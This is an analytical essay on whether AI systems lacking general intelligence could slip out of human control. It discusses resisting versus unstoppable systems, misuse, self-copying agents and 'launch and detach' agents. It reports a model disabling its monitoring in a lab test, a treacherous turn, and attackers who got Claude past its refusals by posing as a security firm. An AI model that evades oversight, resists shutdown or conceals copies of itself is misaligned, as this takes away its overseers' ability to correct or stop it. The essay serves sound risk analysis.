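# Whether Loss of Control Can Arise from AI Systems Lacking General Intelligence

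## What the question asks, and why misuse is a different case

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a trading program might keep placing orders after its owner has cancelled its access, because copies of it run on computers that nobody has located. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a similar definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

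Most writing on loss of control describes a system at least as capable as a person in every area. Bengio and colleagues lean toward this view. They list abilities that would matter, such as deception, persuasion, long-range planning and self-copying, and expect that a system would have to combine several of these over long periods. They concede that experts do not agree on which combination or what level of ability would be needed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

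Part of that disagreement is about what "control" means. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their definition, a town that goes without food because a logistics program has failed has lost control of something, even if anyone could switch the program off. The more usual meaning is control over the AI system itself, which raises a harder question. Could a system with a much narrower range of abilities than a human become impossible to stop, or even act to prevent people from stopping it?

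### Goals, plans and the off switch

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or operators intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to that spot had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training. The agent was very limited, so misalignment, at least, does not require general intelligence.

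A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts when they fail, as a delivery robot does when it meets a locked door and takes another corridor. A planning system also compares whole sequences of actions before it takes any of them, as a chess engine does when it looks several moves ahead. To do this, it needs a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings respond to actions. The chess engine's world model consists of the board, the pieces and the rules.

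Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is, where it runs, and who can change it or shut it down. OpenAI's o3 model showed some of this knowledge during a safety evaluation, when it wrote in its reasoning that the odd task might be a test.

A system can have some of these properties without others. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, as a real planner because it uses a model to make and execute plans in pursuit of an objective. He does not count thermostats or forest fires, however regularly they bring about the same result. But AlphaGo lacks what he calls strategic awareness, which is closely related to situational awareness. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and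 it would use the answer in its plans. AlphaGo models only the game, so it cannot plan to prevent a shutdown, however well it plays.

### Three ways to fall short of general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform most cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Learning and performing are separate abilities, and Carlsmith criticizes the familiar contrast between "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "narrow AI" for conflating them.

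It also matters how demanding the definition of general intelligence is. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or exceeds top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, a standard he notes no human meets. A system could fall short of that standard and still be more capable than any individual person, and few people would be surprised to learn that such a system might escape its operators' control. The question is therefore only interesting under a less demanding definition. Aguirre also treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate quantities. This is useful because people tend to picture limited systems as passive tools, when a self-driving car, for example, acts by itself for hours even though it can do almost nothing except drive.

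There are at least three quite different ways to fall below the lower bar:

- A specialist system has skill in one domain and none outside it. A chess engine may find moves that no human could predict, but, as Aguirre puts it, it will not generally do anything but play chess.
- A broad but weak system attempts many tasks at a modest level. A small language model on a laptop can draft a letter and write a short program, and may well get both slightly wrong.
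- An uneven system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Bengio and colleagues use the word "jagged" for this. Their examples, from early 2026, are systems that answered expert-level science questions and yet struggled to count the objects in a picture.

Evidence about one kind of system that lacks general intelligence may not apply to another. Chess engines have never interfered with their own power supply, but that is little reassurance about a small language model with access to a computer's command line. A chess engine has no means of representing a power supply, while the language model's training text mentions them often. If a small language model tries and fails to copy itself to another machine, it may simply lack the skill, and a somewhat larger model may succeed. A chess engine would never become able to do this by getting better at chess. How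 easily a system with uneven abilities can be contained depends on which abilities it lacks. A model that writes excellent attack code but gives up whenever a website asks for proof of identity might be easy to contain until someone fixes that weakness.

Today's best models are uneven in ability but far from narrow. Some people have called language models narrow because they are trained on one task, predicting text, but Aguirre rightly argues that doing this well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a broad system. So when a leading model disables a monitoring program in a laboratory test, the result is only indirect evidence about narrow systems, because the model already had a working knowledge of computers, offices and AI models like itself. Such an experiment can show that the behaviour does not require full general intelligence, but it usually cannot show how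 much of the model's breadth was needed.

### What a person supplies in misuse

Misuse is harm in which a person supplies the harmful goal and the AI serves it. The person normally also supplies the plan and the knowledge of the world, and fixes things when they fail, so the AI needs only the skill the person lacks. For example, a lock-picking machine needs no information about houses, owners or police if a burglar carries it to the door.

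*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk of loss of control into a misaligned motive, a capability that enables harm, and the evasion of monitoring. In misuse, a person supplies the motive and can take over much of the evasion, so the AI system mainly has to supply the capability. The framework examines capability in three domains, which are sustained autonomous action, cyber attack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Skill at cyber attack or weapons design is as useful to a human wrongdoer as to a runaway system, so a high score on a hacking test does not show whether the risk of misuse or of loss of control has grown. A person directing the system can do without autonomy more easily than the other two capabilities.

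The remedies for misalignment and misuse can even conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential techniques for aligning AI plausibly make misuse easier, because a system that faithfully does whatever its user intends poses little danger of misalignment with that user but a great deal of danger if the user intends harm. The argument concerns AGI, though the paper allows that the same tradeoff may hold, with lower stakes, for present systems.

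A drug-discovery experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022 is a very clear case of the "missing skill". Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for drugs for rare and communicable diseases, had been invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, and its staff wondered how their own software might be misused. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that they reversed one of the software's functions so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours the program had generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including a known nerve agent and others that it scored as more toxic.

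Nobody made any of these substances, so the toxicity of any particular new molecule remains untested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, correctly limits the experiment's result to how easily people can redirect such a tool and how many candidates the search then yields.

The people involved did nearly everything that would count as agency. They had the idea, changed the objective, chose the data and interpreted the output. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and his colleague Sean Ekins then grew uncomfortable and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. The software searched and scored, but it had no representation of weapons, victims or itself. Urbina said the run was no different from the company's ordinary work.

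Experts disagree about how close this came to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may fail in practice. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, who work at the institutions behind the conference, took the result as a wake-up call in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), but also asked readers to see it in a wider context. The dispute hardly matters for loss of control, because a narrow system can be very dangerous without being hard to control. Even if this specialist system did most of the intellectual work toward a terrible weapon, its operators still decided when it started and stopped.

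### Who controlled the 2025 espionage campaign?

The espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025 is a less clear-cut case, because the AI contributed much more than one skill. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude scanned the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

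People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to break-in, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. In a shorter account of the same events, Anthropic estimates that the human operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. They spent far less time on the work than Claude did. In one sequence in the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours before a human review of five to twenty minutes.

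The "80 to 90 percent" figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much control it had. A general who signs four orders in a week does very little of the army's work but still commands it. The attackers also kept Claude from knowing what it was taking part in. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. The plan for the whole campaign stayed with the attackers and their own software, which tracked progress and moved the operation from phase to phase.

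The operators also had to check and correct Claude's output, because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It was an obstacle for the models of 2025, but not one to rely on for long. As models become more reliable, people can hand over more of the planning and correction, and this type of misuse will require many of the same AI abilities as an escape would, although humans would still set the goal.

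Chin and colleagues observe that control is always relative to somebody, and that one group may have it where another has lost it. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but for some period users deceived the model into doing it. The attackers could steer the system throughout. Anthropic had lost the power to direct what these accounts did with its model, but it could still shut them out, and it banned them as it found them over ten days of investigation. Nothing in the episode suggests that Claude did anything to prevent the bans. The episode was a serious misuse of a system with uneven capabilities.

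### When someone launches a system and cannot recall it

Suppose the off switch is missing because the person who launched the system left it out. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) allows for similar cases. It sorts loss-of-control scenarios by whether the AI system actively undermines human control and, if so, whether somebody designed or instructed it to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise counts intentional malicious use among the causes of loss of control. It says some operators may knowingly release self-preserving systems, either because they underestimate the danger or because they accept it for profit or to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues also include people who believe humans should have less control over AI, and people who have grown attached to a particular system and want to free it.

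The same incident can be both misuse and loss of control. Misuse concerns where the harmful goal came from, while loss of control concerns whether anyone can still stop the system. A criminal who releases an agent to commit fraud, and builds it so that nobody can call it back, has misused AI and also created a loss of control. So has someone who releases an AI worm, which is self-spreading software that uses a language model to decide how to reach each new machine. If a hobbyist sets a harmless money-making agent running and then loses the only password needed to stop it, that is loss of control without misuse.

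The criminal can no longer stop the agent, and neither can the police, the victims or the companies whose computers host it. It is fair to say the criminal gave up control on purpose rather than losing it, but the others never gave it up.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of such a system. It examines agents that someone could "launch and detach", and describes four levels. At the first level, an agent depends on a human sponsor for accounts and computing power, and stops when the sponsor shuts it down. At the second, it earns at least as much as it spends on model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, but its host can still switch it off. At the third, it rents new machines and copies itself, and the line of copies persists as long as new ones start faster than people shut the old ones down. At the fourth, it also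 revises its own methods when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues assume throughout that the agent keeps the high-level objective its developer gave it. The system may therefore serve a human purpose from start to finish, even though no human can stop it. They do expect problems with how the agent pursues that objective. An agent whose objective is revenue may find that illegal work pays better and drift toward it without anyone having planned that. In that case, a launch that began as ordinary business would produce misalignment as well.

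They say no fully self-sovereign agent exists. Part of their evidence, a 2.5 percent success rate on freelance-style projects, comes from 2025 agents and is now dated. It is harder to tell whether the other obstacles they cite, errors that build up over long tasks and the instability of systems that modify themselves, are also out of date. They also expect two designs that pay the developer to appear early. In one, all the copies draw on a shared wallet, and the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the money. In the other, each copy keeps a private wallet for its own running costs and passes on part of any surplus to the developer, who does not control the wallet. A developer's wish for profit therefore does not guarantee that the developer will keep control of the agent.

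*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes another way to lose control of an agent without any misuse, which is for its owner to die. The paper is speculative design, a fiction set in 2035, but it starts from a real system. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs language-model agents that hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep, and produce successor agents. Agents of this type can run on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by thousands of independent computers, and can keep their keys in sealed hardware that even the person who deployed them cannot open. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the agent keeps trading, and nobody is left to notice if its behaviour changes.

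Saying that these agents have "no kill switch" is an overstatement, though. They stop running when their money runs out, although anyone can revive them by topping up the wallet. Hu and Fangting themselves mention that currency issuers could freeze the agents' funds and that other services could refuse to deal with them. Qu and colleagues note that most existing agents depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies, which one change in a platform's rules could end.

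A deliberate launch is probably the easiest way for a system without general intelligence to get out of human control, since the launcher can provide the goal, the plan, the money and a place to run. The launcher cannot provide repairs afterwards, and how much intelligence those take depends on the system's surroundings. An agent that must keep finding new hosts and customers while companies try to remove it needs something like the fourth level that Qu and colleagues describe. A program on a blockchain may need almost none, because other people keep it running on their computers for their own reasons. The DAO, an investment fund that existed as blockchain code, contained no AI, yet halting it in 2016 took a contested change to the entire network it ran on.

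## Unstoppable or resisting: two senses of loss of control

The DAO was hard to halt even though it did nothing to resist. A language model that disables its monitoring program during a laboratory test interferes with oversight, but its overseers can still end the test at any time.

People use "loss of control" to describe both unstoppable systems and resisting ones. An unstoppable system is one that people cannot halt or reverse without unacceptable losses, whether or not it hinders their efforts. A resisting system acts in ways that make it harder or impossible for people to stop or correct it. The intelligence a system needs is very different in the two cases, so whether a limited AI could get out of control depends on which sense is meant.

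### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define an unstoppable system unusually strictly and call it "prepotent" AI. Deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. A system that survives only because governments disagree about stopping it is therefore not prepotent. AI that meets only the first condition is roughly what the funder Open Philanthropy called "transformative", and people might still be able to undo its effects.

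Critch and Krueger deliberately wrote the definition without specifying how intelligent the system is or whether it has goals. Worries about losing control of AI usually started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence", an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. Critch and Krueger agree that such a system could plausibly threaten human survival, but note that a system would not need all of those skills to do so. They also think Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to assume something like a rational agent, which chooses its actions to advance its goals, and they prefer not to rely on that assumption. They count any collection of automated decision-making units as an "AI system", whether or not the units cooperate, so a group of simple trading programs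 would qualify.

They suggest three capabilities that might each make a system prepotent:

- Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals.
- Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources.
- Replication speed is the ability to copy itself and consume physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene.

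Critch and Krueger illustrate replication speed by comparing the AI system to a virus that kills a large animal. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, a task they call "a domain-specific problem".

Not all of these capabilities support the claim that a limited system could be unstoppable. A system that could out-research every scientist on Earth would have general intelligence, or something close enough that the difference hardly matters. Social acumen is harder to classify, because it is unclear how much else a system must understand to manipulate a government. Only fast replication is clearly possible for a system that is stupid in most respects.

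The virus analogy shows that this is possible in principle, which is all that Critch and Krueger use it for. But viruses evolved their skill at evading immune systems over a very long time inside their hosts, and an AI system would have to get an equivalent skill from its designers, its training, or trial and error after its release. An immune system also cannot invent a vaccine, while people can create new defences after a threat appears. A single narrow skill is much more likely to defeat a fixed defence than a defence that people keep redesigning.

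### Passive and active loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report* calls a loss of control active when AI systems undermine human control. It calls the loss passive when people delegate important decisions to AI systems and those decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or encourage meaningful oversight. Researchers have focused mostly on unintended active scenarios.

The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only active scenarios. Bengio and colleagues include among the relevant capabilities theory of mind (the ability to infer people's beliefs, motives and reasoning) and the ability to evade monitoring. These are abilities for outwitting people, so the full list unsurprisingly resembles a description of a capable person.

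Passive loss of control requires none of the abilities a system would need to resist being shut down. Suppose that every bank in a country uses the same program to decide who gets a loan, and that the banks have dismissed the staff who used to decide. The program can do nothing else and has no awareness that it is running. The banks could switch it off at any time, but nobody would be able to get a mortgage for months because there would be no staff to make the decisions.

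*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can begin, drawing partly on interviews with 14 experts. As an agent proves useful, its operators review its output less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. The paper models two threats. One is an agent that escapes and acquires resources, which would require capabilities that current systems have not fully shown. The other is an agent that an institution deploys legitimately but that then exceeds its intended role, which would require only existing capabilities.

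Active loss of control involves a resisting system almost by definition, but passive loss of control is not the same as having an unstoppable system. If the banks had kept their loan officers, they could have replaced the program in a week.

Researchers have good reason to concentrate on active scenarios. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) study only power-seeking systems, because a system that resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable. They accept that an unpredictable system without goals could also cause loss of control as they define it.

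Gruetzemacher (2026) explains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an adversary adapts to countermeasures, whereas an accidental process stops once people break the connections that sustain it. He therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange, and deliberate escalation against adversaries. Even after containing an adversarial system, people would need to find any dormant copies before lifting the restrictions.

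This is mostly right, but accidents can be harder to end than it suggests. Gruetzemacher counts long-term dependence on AI as an accident, and a society that has forgotten how to run its farms without AI cannot simply disconnect it. A computer worm can also keep reinfecting machines people have just cleaned, without adapting.

### Severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort scenarios by their consequences. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They placed each of the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. From this they derived three degrees:

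- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. An example is an OpenAI agent that bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which they adapted from a threshold the US government uses for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
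- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios, which all end in human extinction, fall here.

This scheme does not depend on whether the system resists. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take the affected systems offline. Stix and colleagues also think a "pure malfunction", a failure without misalignment, could trigger a loss of control as serious as one caused by misalignment.

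One weakness of the scheme for the question of limited systems is that the scenarios contained little information about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both the severity and persistence axes. Any severe scenario on their graph is therefore also persistent, yet severity and persistence differ in some of the most interesting cases. For example, a harmless money-making agent that nobody can shut down is very persistent but not at all severe, and it fits none of the three degrees.

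The other weakness is that persistence covers the harmful process as well as the AI system. If an AI system released a pathogen that caused a pandemic, and its operators switched the system off a minute later, the event would still count as highly persistent because the pandemic would continue. But the operators would not have lost control of the AI for more than a minute.

### The four combinations

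A system may or may not resist, and people may or may not be able to stop it. This gives four combinations:

| | People can stop it at acceptable cost | People cannot stop it at acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|
| **It does not resist** | A shopping agent buys an item when its user asked only for prices. The user closes the agent and returns the item. | A simple self-copying program reinfects computers faster than people can clean them. |
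| **It resists** | A language model disables its monitoring program in a laboratory test. The researchers end the test. | An agent hides copies of itself, works out how people are finding them, and changes its methods. |

The agent that hides its copies is hypothetical. As of June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed real-world incident of either threat they model.

Whether a system is unstoppable depends heavily on what counts as an "acceptable cost". People could stop any self-copying program by turning off every computer in the world. They would never do that to get rid of a nuisance, but they might do something close to it to survive. The most drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's plan to prevent an existential disaster include shutting down power supplies, which would have catastrophic side effects. A system can therefore be unstoppable partly because it does too little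 harm to justify such measures. People will sacrifice more to stop a more harmful system, so a nuisance's survival for years is fairly weak evidence that a deadly system could survive too.

The shopping agent needs almost nothing beyond the skills for its task. Its world model can be limited to web pages and prices, without including the fact that it is an AI or that its user can close it. Its plans can end with the purchase. Even a much simpler program can make a mistake that its owner has to correct.

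A self-copying program needs one reliable way into the next computer and an instruction to repeat it. It does not need situational awareness or the ability to compare possible courses of action. Its author may have needed a good model of computer networks to write it, but the program does not contain one. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay about AI by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety is a property of a whole system. The same is true of being unstoppable, even for the simplest software. Anyone can delete a self-copying program from a single isolated laptop, but the identical program on a million badly maintained computers may be impossible to eradicate. Such a program works only while conditions stay as its author expected. Once people close the security hole it uses, it needs another method, and it cannot find one by itself.

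To resist, the language model in the laboratory has to interfere with the means of stopping it, and how much intelligence this takes depends on where the resistance comes from. A programmer who writes an ordinary computer virus can add a line of code that turns off antivirus software. The virus needs no knowledge of its own to resist, because the programmer had that knowledge. Training could produce a similar habit in an AI system if blocking an interruption happened to earn a reward. A system needs more intelligence to work out for itself that people are about to shut it down and to find a way to prevent this. It must have some situational awareness, a world model that includes people and the off switch, and at least a short plan. It need not be any good at what would come next, such as surviving outside the laboratory.

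The case that loss of control requires broad intelligence is strongest for the agent that hides its copies, because it has to cope with people who try one method after another. A fixed trick may work once, but after that the agent must estimate what its opponents know, predict what they will do, and recover from its own mistakes over weeks or months. It would probably need most of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues list, all at the same time.

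Even so, a system can both resist and be unstoppable without being clever. One example is a fast-spreading worm that also turns off antivirus software. Its resistance is crude, and people would struggle to stop it mainly because it spreads so fast. Broad intelligence becomes important when the resistance itself is why people cannot stop the system.

### How wide should the definition be?

If the spread of a computer worm can count as loss of control, then a program that has no general intelligence, and isn't even AI, can cause it. One could object that this defines the term so broadly that narrow systems can trivially cause loss of control.

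The objection has some force against Chin and colleagues, who argue that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence. In their account, staying in control requires four things: the ability to set and revise goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and subordinate goals that fit the higher ones. AI can undermine any of these without gaining control of anything itself. For example, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may be unable to process it all.

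That is a real problem, and definitions based only on the AI system miss it. But the same framework also covers a truck driver with the sun in his eyes, and a chef and an assistant who both salt the food. Nobody doubted that a limited AI could cause trouble of that kind. Chin and colleagues do say that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. An oversalted meal can therefore count as only a low-level loss, but the claim that people can lose control to simple AI is also uninformative unless the level is specified.

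Official definitions can be nearly as broad. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that, read literally, this covers an AI system that cheats to score well on a test. They argue for excluding such minor failures, which they call deviations, partly because policymakers who keep hearing them described as "loss of control" may come to dismiss the whole subject. They concede that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events.

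The best reply to the objection is that people care whether they can recover, whatever the cause. If a hospital can no longer stop its own software from changing patients' prescriptions, the patients are in the same danger whether the software is scheming or broken. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, takes this view. It describes models that diverge from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes, and it does not require the model to resist. Gruetzemacher also considers how hard it is to regain control before considering whether the cause is an accident or an adversary.

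This reply works because a definition can allow many causes and still limit which outcomes count. If loss of control means that people cannot recover without unacceptable sacrifices, the definition excludes the salty meal, the unwanted purchase and a database that someone restores from a backup. A worm counts only if people cannot clear it up without such sacrifices. Whether any limited system has met that standard, or could, is a factual question with no trivial answer.

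The cause of a loss of control still matters as evidence of how hard recovery will be. This is a good reason to find out whether a system resists, but it does not justify making resistance part of the definition.

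## The argument that escaping human control takes general intelligence

A worm that spreads faster than people can clean it up may need hardly any intelligence. The argument that loss of control takes general intelligence is about a different kind of system, one that people cannot stop because it keeps getting the better of them. Writers on AI risk rarely set this argument out as a whole, but its parts appear in several of their works, including some by people who reject the conclusion. It runs as follows:

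1. The system has to recognise that people could stop it. Otherwise it has no reason to do anything about them.
2. It has to find a way round them, for example by hiding its activity, moving to another computer, or persuading someone to leave it alone.
3. It has to acquire resources, because a program needs hardware and electricity, and somebody has to pay for both.
4. It has to keep adapting, because people will respond. They can call on programmers, police, bankers, electricians and anyone else whose skills might help.
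5. Failure at any of these tasks ends the attempt.

A system that can do all of this has to understand computers, money, institutions and people, and cope with situations nobody prepared it for, which is close to a description of general intelligence.

### How strong are the premises?

For a language model, the easiest part of escaping human control is probably recognising that people could stop it. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. A chess engine doesn't recognise that people could stop it, so it never reaches the later tasks unless a programmer has built in the resistance.

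The resources a system needs depend on what it is doing. Carlsmith notes that a semiconductor factory costs billions of dollars and that people tend to notice activity on that scale. This is a serious obstacle for a system trying to dominate the world's industry, but a small model that only has to keep itself running may need no more than a rented server.

The argument rests mostly on the need to keep adapting. As Carlsmith points out, a system that outperforms the best individual people, even by a wide margin, does not necessarily outperform the best human organisations with the best available technology, including other AI systems. Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle about control systems, holds roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways to vary. Aguirre uses the law to argue that people could not control a superintelligence any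 more than a fern could control General Motors. The law seems to give equal reason to doubt that a narrow system could fend off a whole society. The comparison is loose, though, because the system only has to keep running, not control anyone.

However, the fourth premise describes what people could do, which may be much more than they actually do. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. Humanity collectively has every human skill, but somebody must notice a problem, think it worth solving and pay for the solution. If a runaway program does little harm, a single system administrator with too much other work may be the only person trying to stop it.

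Human-level general intelligence may not be enough to escape human control. Aguirre allows that AI as capable as a human expert might be manageable even if it acts autonomously, since the world already contains many very smart people and they are "more-or-less manageable". He worries, however, that AI would not stay at that level. Even if he is right that expert-level AI might be manageable, a less capable system might still escape, because software has advantages that people lack. It does not tire, it can run faster on more hardware, and copies of it with the same expertise can run in many places at once.

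### From superintelligence to three conditions

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the most demanding version of this argument. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) summarises the story that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told, in which AI grows steadily more powerful until one system can improve itself. That system then outperforms all others by many orders of magnitude and becomes a "singleton", in effect a world government.

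Strategic ability is central to this argument. Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give an agent reasons to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve its own thinking, develop technology and gather resources. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people can still correct it and rebels once they no longer can. To do this, the AI must understand what its overseers are looking for, judge whether a rebellion would succeed, and wait until one would.

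But Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually every domain. At most, his account shows that this extreme form of general intelligence is sufficient for escape. It does not show that general intelligence is necessary, because it leaves open whether a lesser system could also be hard to stop.

Carlsmith asks for less. He concentrates on systems that meet three conditions.

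Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith uses this condition to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. It does not require skill at everything, and he says it is weaker than "AGI" or "superintelligence".

The other two conditions are agentic planning, which AlphaGo does within its game, and strategic awareness, which it lacks because it models nothing outside the game. The argument includes them so that Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation and resources applies. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans with an accurate model of power has an incentive to seek it and can act on that incentive. Without the planning or the model, power might still be useful to the system, but that would not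 affect what it does.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply two towns, but in certain storms a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one, which could badly hurt people. Still, the system does not hack into other computers to improve its calculations or interfere when engineers try to take it off the grid. He thinks such systems can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, so it is hard to see why people would fail to contain them before the whole species was at risk.

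This is a good reason to require planning and awareness for the outcome he has in mind, the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, which is about as extreme as prepotent AI. It is a weaker reason to require them for smaller losses of control. He also doesn't require breadth of skill. In his view, even a specialised system that meets the three conditions could be very dangerous, and one that is highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely. Such a system needs a broad understanding of its situation but has to excel at only one or two things, so it is better described as uneven than as generally intelligent.

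Carlsmith warns that people often assume an AI system will need a certain ability for a task because humans use it, and he thinks the track record of such claims is "quite poor". For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little big-picture understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected driving to require it. People use general intelligence to escape from prison because that is the kind of intelligence they have, so their example doesn't show that software would need it to escape.

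### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre considers the danger most acute when a system combines high autonomy (acting with little outside input or oversight), high generality (handling a broad and adaptable range of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In 2025 he wrote that only humans had all three.

He considers systems with just one of the properties the least problematic. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable; a small language model, which is only general; and AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow and very controllable. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but also riskier, and will take major effort to manage.

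His proposals for legal liability use the same grading. A company whose system had all three properties would be liable for any harm the system did, even without fault, and in some cases individuals could face criminal liability. If one property were missing, or if the company could guarantee that it was manageable, the usual fault-based rules would apply. Self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, would stay under existing regulations.

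The grading is a sensible basis for rules but weak evidence about which systems can escape. AlphaGo gets its low grade partly because it is "very controllable", so it cannot show that capable narrow systems are controllable in general. A simple self-copying program would also rank among the least problematic systems because it is autonomous and nothing else, yet it may be very hard to eradicate.

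Aguirre seems aware of this, because he makes exceptions. He would forbid self-replicating and evolving systems outright, along with systems designed to escape enclosure. He would also put an expert virology system under stricter rules, even if it were narrow and passive. The virology exception is easy to explain as a precaution against misuse, but the ban on self-replicating systems is harder to reconcile with the idea that loss of control requires all three properties.

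He also doubts that systems will keep the grade they start with. Greatly increasing any one of the properties tends to increase the others, and it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, the absence of one property is reassuring only until someone adds it.

### Capable services without an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether highly capable AI has to be an agent. He proposes thinking of general intelligence as a collection of services. Each service performs certain tasks, and some develop new services. Together they could eventually provide everything people hope to get from a superintelligent agent, without any single system having goals for the world's future.

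Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, outputs another text, and stops. It might translate better with more knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering than any person has. But if developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only for translating. Surviving until next week would not improve its current translation. Drexler argues that instrumental goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources go with open-ended final goals about the indefinite future, and that high intelligence alone does not produce these instrumental goals.

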